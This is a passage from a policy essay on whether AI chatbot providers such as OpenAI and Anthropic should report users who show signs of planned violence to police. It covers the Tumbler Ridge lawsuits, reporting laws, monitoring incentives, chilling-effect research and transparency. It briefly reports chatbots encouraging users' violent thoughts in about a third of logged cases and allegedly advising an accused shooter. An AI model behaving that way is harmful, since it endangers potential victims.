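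Lior reports that the father's suit against Google over Gemini also combines claims of strict product liability (liability for a defective product even if the maker was careful) and negligence. The suit alleges that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. Lior prefers the duty-to-warn argument because a court can judge it by asking what people at the company knew and did, without deciding whether software is a product or how the model works.

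Causation will be difficult to prove in the cases about failure to report. Civil plaintiffs normally have to show that the defendant's failure more probably than not contributed to the harm. If preventing the Tumbler Ridge attack through a police report required four steps to succeed, each step would need a probability of about 84% for the overall probability to reach one half. OpenAI's lawyers can make the same point without the arithmetic by describing everything that the police, doctors and courts had already tried.

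OpenAI argues that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in British Columbia because the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) adds that a California court cannot subpoena much of the evidence or many of the witnesses. That is true of the officers and doctors, but the people who decided not to report the account worked for a company in San Francisco, and the complaint centres on their decision. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

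British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. The province wants OpenAI to pay its recovery costs, including the cost of replacing the school, and seeks a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat history. The request for an order may matter more than the money, because it could give a court influence over OpenAI's referral criteria.

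Judge Corley's order of 3 December dealt with access to the chat logs, not with OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn.

In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, Tech Times UK reports. The state also opened a criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims that the chatbot had advised the man accused of the Florida State University shooting. Criminal liability would be harder to establish than negligence, because prosecutors usually have to prove what somebody at the company knew or intended. OpenAI's defence in the victims' suit is that it could not have known what the student planned, and this argument would be even stronger in a criminal court.

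### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

Congress has considered general reporting duties. A 2015 bill sponsored by Senator Dianne Feinstein, modeled on the child abuse law, would have required internet companies to report terrorist activity that they actually knew about. The See Something, Say Something Online Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced in 2020 and again in 2021, also covered signs of violent crime. Under that bill, a company that failed to report something it should reasonably have known about could have lost its legal immunity for what users post. Congress passed neither bill.

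From February 2022, a German law required large social networks to send certain criminal posts, including death threats, to the federal police, along with data identifying the user. Google and Meta challenged it, and within weeks a court in Cologne found that this duty conflicted with EU rules on which country may regulate an online company. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act now imposes a similar duty across the EU.

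These laws concerned posts, which often contain a complete threat that an employee can recognise. A reporting law for chatbots would have to define what must be reported when the user has only asked questions or written a story. If it required reports of any "sign" of violence, providers would report novelists and frightened parents to the police as a precaution. Tennessee's requirement that schools report every threat of mass violence similarly brought the police to a 13-year-old who had made a joke.

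### Whether liability punishes the provider that looks

OpenAI faces the Tumbler Ridge suits partly because its software flagged an account and its employees read it. A provider that had never looked would not have had a debate that a newspaper could report or a decision it had to defend. Lior acknowledges that a broad duty could give companies a reason to stop monitoring, since they might think they can't be liable for what they don't know.

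The worked example of 100 future attackers shows how large this effect could be. The provider missed 27 of them, including eight whom a human reviewer had cleared. For each of those eight, the provider has a record that an employee read the conversation and closed the case. If only actual knowledge creates liability, the provider could face eight strong lawsuits, while a provider with no monitoring would miss all 100 attackers and face no such lawsuits.

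The result is different if liability also depends on what a company should have known. The provider that looked can then defend its 27 misses by showing that it took reasonable care, while the one that did not look has no such defence for any of the 100. *Tarasoff* imposed this kind of duty on therapists. Mosk's version, and Lior's proposal for a duty that begins after human review, are fairer to a company that can't predict violence, but they also make it cheaper not to employ reviewers.

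Lior's expectation that courts will reject wilful blindness, now that the danger is well known, may be too optimistic. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack simply by knowing that the Islamic State used their services and doing too little about it. The case concerned a different kind of liability, but it suggests that a general awareness that some users are dangerous may not be enough to make a company liable.

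Child abuse reporting provides some evidence of what companies do when the law doesn't require them to search. Many American providers search anyway, but their efforts differ enormously. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports to the national clearinghouse, while Google made about 1.5 million. The companies offer different services, so the gap isn't an exact measure of effort, but it is hard to explain without large differences in how much they searched.

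There is no public sign that chatbot providers are monitoring less because of the lawsuits. OpenAI has loosened its criteria and published a count of its referrals. It would also struggle to stop monitoring, because it needs the same systems to detect fraud, cyberattacks and child abuse, and because suits that blame the chatbot's own answers would continue either way. The incentive to monitor less is probably stronger for a small company that has not yet built a review team, or for one that can present its lack of monitoring as a privacy feature. Lior thinks a duty might lead companies to make chats inaccessible to their staff unless a classifier flags them, which would protect most users' privacy but make detection depend entirely on the classifier.

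Lawmakers could reduce the problem by judging a provider's procedures instead of its individual misses. A company would be liable if it had no reasonable system to detect and review threats, and protected if it had one and a reviewer made an honest mistake. California's rule for therapists already works partly this way, because a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police has met the duty whatever happens next. A provider's protection would also have to cover documented decisions not to report. Otherwise its lawyers would find it safest to refer every doubtful case, which would harm users.

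## How to weigh privacy against escalation

American law leaves a provider largely free to choose which users it reports, so the provider must decide how much privacy to trade for safety. Scanning, reading and reporting are separate intrusions on privacy that affect very different numbers of people. In the worked example with 1.2 billion users, software scanned everyone's chats, reviewers read those of about 12,000 people, and the provider gave the police 673 names.

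### Scanning, reading and reporting

A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so a classifier that scores the same message reveals nothing new to any person. If a high score only makes the chatbot answer more carefully or offer a crisis line, the user loses very little privacy. People who object to scanning mostly worry about what it makes possible, since a provider that can search every chat for talk of killing can also search for talk of abortion or protest, and a government may order it to.

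Having a stranger read a chat is more intrusive, even if no action follows. OpenAI says that it limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. But Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two users, who allege that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. If they are right, people read far more chats than the few that suggest violence.

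Wrongly reporting a user to the state does the most damage, because police can search and arrest people and the provider can't take the information back. The effect also depends on the country, since a report about a threat to a president might save a life in one country and send a harmless dissident to prison in another. A person who knows OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that the triggers for a referral can vary with each country's regulations.

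A provider can therefore justify scanning conversations without having justified reporting people to the police. Evidence that police visits go wrong is a reason to report fewer people, but not to stop scanning for signs of desperation.

### The case for broad reporting

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian authorities promised to make technology companies report threats. British Columbia's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, repeated her call for stronger AI regulation in November (Owen, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*). The victims' families argue in their lawsuits that OpenAI should have told the police. Their moral argument is strong, because the people in danger never agreed to let a company keep the threat secret.

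Many threat assessors favour sharing because warning signs are usually scattered. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations worry about making a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it", even after documenting their concern. On this view, a provider that can see only part of a case shouldn't try to settle it. The police may also find people the provider can't see. *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post, reports that on 14 October 2026 US authorities charged a Washington State man with conspiring with the Tumbler Ridge attacker to plan the shooting. If the charge is true and the two were already in contact in June 2025, a police inquiry then might have led to him.

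Pooling information could help distinguish attackers from harmless users, as a rough calculation shows. In the worked example, 81 attackers and 12,000 harmless users remained before the human review. If the provider sent all of them to the police, and the police held a record of an earlier violent or armed crisis for 30% of the attackers and 1% of the harmless users, they would find records for about 24 attackers and 120 harmless people. One in six people with a record would therefore be an attacker, compared with one in nine of those the human reviewer picked out using the chats alone.

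But the police would have received the names of 12,000 harmless people to get this result, and the records would have missed 57 of the 81 attackers. The argument for pooling information is sound, but it supports sending cases to someone who can check them discreetly rather than sending officers to each address.

### The case for a narrow duty

Under a narrow duty, a provider would have to act only on a serious threat it knows about, against someone it can identify, and usually only if the attack seemed imminent. Users could understand this rule in advance. It would intrude on few people and resemble the confidentiality exception that therapists already work under. It also would not require providers to scan conversations. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that compulsory surveillance is "probably a bridge too far", though she finds it hard to dismiss the worry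 that AI gives attackers information they previously lacked.

A threat can be specific and still not be serious. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over alleged threats against its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Al Jazeera, the user had claimed to own a rifle and suggested that he had Amodei "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. The report still seems reasonable, because nobody could have known from the chat whether he was joking. If every mistaken report ended this mildly, providers could accept many more of them.

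The narrow duty fails in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the known scenarios from the first account named the wrong place and the attack was eight months away. Dropping the imminence requirement would help, because a provider could then have to act on an identifiable target or concrete preparations, however distant the date. This would still not clearly cover someone who had only written violent scenarios, and I think the duty should not extend to them, because nearly all the people who write such scenarios are harmless.

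### The case for strong confidentiality

Michael German, the former FBI agent who doubts that police handle such reports well, also warns that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms. But he told Mother Jones that a company whose product can encourage people to do harm should be liable for that harm. Such liability would give companies a reason to fix what their chatbots say to violent users, which they can do without reporting the users to anyone.

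Critics also doubt that providers are fit to judge users. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that AI companies lack therapists' expertise and accountability (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). She adds that biased training data could lead monitoring tools to flag members of minority groups more often.

Sam Altman has called for a legal privilege for conversations with AI, like the one for talking to a doctor or lawyer. In a podcast interview in July 2025, he said that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things and that a court could make OpenAI hand over those conversations. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* made the same point a year later. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996) because treatment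 depends on patients speaking frankly. People who confide in a chatbot arguably need the same freedom.

A privilege mainly limits what a court can demand. It would not by itself stop a provider from volunteering a chat to the police, and Altman doesn't want it to. In his September 2025 post *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, he wrote that threats to someone's life and plans to harm others could still go to human review. The Supreme Court likewise suggested that the therapist's privilege would give way if only disclosure could avert a serious threat. Altman's proposal is therefore compatible with a narrow duty. OpenAI also has an interest in the privilege, which could keep chats out of lawsuits against the company.

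Business accounts already offer something close to strong confidentiality, and one of Mother Jones's industry sources said that AI companies often use this promise to sell them. That makes it hard to argue that the same privacy would be intolerable for everyone else. But a provider has a weaker claim to secrecy if its own product makes the danger worse. A therapist who keeps a secret is also treating the patient, whereas the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases.

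### Whether people say less when they think someone is watching

Kitson reports a fear that constant monitoring will discourage people from using chatbots for mental health support or private reflection. No study seems to have measured this for chatbots, so the evidence comes from research on searching, reading, writing and medical care.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the leaks and found a drop of roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker) studied 282 Google search terms in 11 countries and found that people searched less for terms that independent raters thought could get them into trouble with the US government. Both studies compare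 periods before and after a single event, so other news could explain part of the change. But the drop was concentrated in sensitive subjects, which suggests that awareness of surveillance contributed.

Writers reported similar caution. In 2013, PEN America, which defends free expression, surveyed about 520 American writers, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Its members care more about the issue than most people do, and those who answered may have cared most.

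In a medical experiment, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) had 562 California high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% of the students said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor did not mention it. After an unconditional promise, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% after a promise with exceptions. The appointments were imaginary, but the second comparison is close to the choice an AI provider faces. Admitting that there are exceptions loses some trust, but far from all of it.

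The most worrying result comes from a Maryland clinic for people with sexual disorders. Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991) found that when the state required psychiatrists to report child sexual abuse that patients disclosed in treatment, such disclosures fell from about 21 a year to zero. The law did not increase the number of abused children the clinic identified. The study covers only one clinic, and its patients were confessing to crimes they had already committed. The evidence on violent thoughts is weaker and consists mainly of the surveys Edwards cites, in which therapists said patients had become more reluctant to talk.

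A chilling effect could harm detection accuracy as well as privacy. Suppose publicity about police reports led a third of the 100 future attackers in the worked example to stop revealing anything, while harmless users such as novelists carried on as before. The provider would refer about 49 attackers instead of 73, along with the same 600 harmless users, and the positive predictive value would fall from 11% to about 7.5%. Some of those attackers might avoid the chatbot altogether and lose its help with planning, which would be a benefit. Harmless people with intrusive thoughts might also go quiet and lose a source of support.

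ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users since OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report them, so there was no mass departure. But users may have stayed but confided less. OpenAI could test this by comparing how often people mentioned violent or suicidal thoughts before and after the disclosure, using only totals.

The evidence favours different thresholds for the three intrusions. A provider can let weak signs change the chatbot's answer, require stronger signs before an employee reads the chat, and require much stronger signs before it tells the police. It should also explain this publicly, because people who believe every dark remark reaches the police have the most reason to keep quiet.

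### Sending less, and not always to the police

Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether safety and privacy are zero-sum. Some of the conflict comes from design, since a provider that decides to report someone can still choose how much to send and to whom.

Under minimal disclosure, the provider sends the user's identity, the relevant exchanges and a short explanation, and the police need a warrant for the rest. OpenAI already applies a version of this to parents, who receive only the information they need to support a teenager's safety. But a small selection can mislead. The lawyer for the accused father in Brazil complained that investigators got the father's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Sending only twenty alarming messages out of 13,000 would also mislead, so the explanation should mention innocent context, such as a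 novel the user has been writing for two years.

A provider could send cases that aren't urgent to a threat assessment team or a crisis service instead of going straight to the police. These services can talk to the person's school or family without treating the person as a suspect. Dee and Pyne (2022) studied a programme in Denver that sent a mental health clinician and a paramedic to certain emergency calls instead of police, and found that reports of minor crimes fell by 34% in the areas it served. The programme did not handle violent emergencies, so this is only indirect support. Many places have no team to call, and a crisis worker can't search a house or remove a gun. If the team then has to bring in the police, they will get involved later than if the provider had contacted them directly.

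### A clearing house for threats

American providers report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit. The centre reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement, according to OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025. Some people now propose a similar independent body for threats. Kitson says it could assess threats and manage data sharing without compromising users' anonymity.

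The provider might send a transcript without the user's name to specialists, who would assess it and ask for the name only if they thought someone should intervene. They could apply one standard to every company, learn from the outcomes, and recognise a person who moved from one chatbot to another after a ban. They would also have no stake in the result. Anthropic had to decide whether to report a threat against its own chief executive, and a company in that position may find it hard to be impartial.

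The clearing house could not check police records or link accounts without identifying details, and these checks are the main benefit of pooling information. One compromise is to let the specialists see the name only after they judge the transcript worrying, and to give the police nothing until the checks are complete.

The comparison with child abuse also has weaknesses. Reviewers can't confirm a planned attack by looking at a chat, as they often can with an abuse image, and the number of reports could become unmanageable. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 child safety reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, although several can concern the same user. If fear of lawsuits led providers to report threats on that scale, the specialists would have no time to assess them. Urgent cases would need to go straight to the police anyway.

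The clearing house might not count as independent, either. In United States v. Ackerman (2016), a federal appeals court held that the child abuse centre was a governmental entity under the Fourth Amendment, largely because of the special powers Congress had given it. If a court said the same of a threat clearing house, sending it a chat would already be disclosure to the state. Hackers or a future government could also misuse its list of people suspected of planning violence, most of whom would be harmless.

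### Notice, appeal and deletion

Users should know the rules for reporting before they confide in a chatbot. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that two Anthropic referrals within six weeks became public in 2026, but that the company has published no threshold for making them. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that one of the referrals led to a second-degree felony charge against a Florida woman. A provider can publish what kinds of danger it reports without revealing how its software detects them.

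Telling a particular user about a referral is riskier, because it could prompt an attack or give the person time to hide evidence. American wiretap law generally requires a judge to have the target notified within 90 days after surveillance ends, and allows postponement for good cause. A provider could delay its notice on the same schedule, which would at least let a wrongly reported person find out why officers came to the door.

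OpenAI lets users appeal bans but has not announced a way to appeal a referral to the police. An appeal can't undo a police visit, but it could restore an account, correct the provider's file and require the provider to tell the police that it made a mistake. Users can't appeal a referral they don't know about, so the provider would have to notify them.

Deleting files quickly reduces the damage from a leak and leaves less for anyone to search, but it also makes it harder to assess threats accurately. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat, Kitson reports. A three-month limit on keeping flagged cases would have erased the Tumbler Ridge file before the attack, while a one-year limit would have kept it. Providers could keep the short record of each serious case for a year and delete the rest of the conversation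 sooner, unless the case is still open.

### What outsiders can check

An outside auditor could read a random sample of dismissed cases and referrals, judge each without knowing what the provider had decided, and publish how often the auditor and provider agreed. This would expose careless reviewers and any pattern of executives overruling specialists, but it would not reliably find missed attackers. In the worked example, the reviewer cleared about 11,400 harmless users and eight attackers. A random sample of 400 of these cases would contain none of the eight about three times in four, and the auditor might also clear any attacker it did contain. Auditing also means that another stranger reads private chats, so the sample should be small and weighted towards close decisions.

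Published counts intrude less on privacy, and OpenAI has released some. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI says it received 75 requests for the content of chats or files and disclosed data in 62, covering 84 accounts. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests.

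These figures cover only government requests. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals over violence on its own initiative in the third quarter of 2026, so it now probably contacts the police about users more often than governments request the content of their chats. The public has only a single rounded total for those referrals.

| What outsiders would want to know | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
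| How often governments ask for user data | Counts by type of request, every six months |
| How often it reports users over violence | "Over 200" for one quarter |
| How many users its software flags and its staff review | Nothing |
| Which countries and agencies receive referrals | Nothing beyond individual cases |
| What the police found | Links to news reports on two cases |
| How many bans and referrals were mistakes | Nothing |

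OpenAI's Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and every six months after that, is supposed to explain how the company's systems detect and respond to violence and how well its safeguards work. But Rijo points out that the company has not committed to any particular metric, and its promise to share "meaningful findings" lets it decide which findings are meaningful.

The most useful figures would be the number of users at each stage, from flag to referral, and what the police concluded about each referred user. Referrals to small countries would have to appear in regional totals, so that nobody could identify the person. Publishing only the referral total could do harm, because a company under pressure to look vigilant can raise it by reporting more harmless people. For example, if the first report shows only that OpenAI made 450 referrals in six months, readers won't be able to tell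 whether the threshold is in the right place. They could begin to judge that if the report also showed that police found a serious danger in 60 cases, found no danger in 250, and never replied about the other 140.
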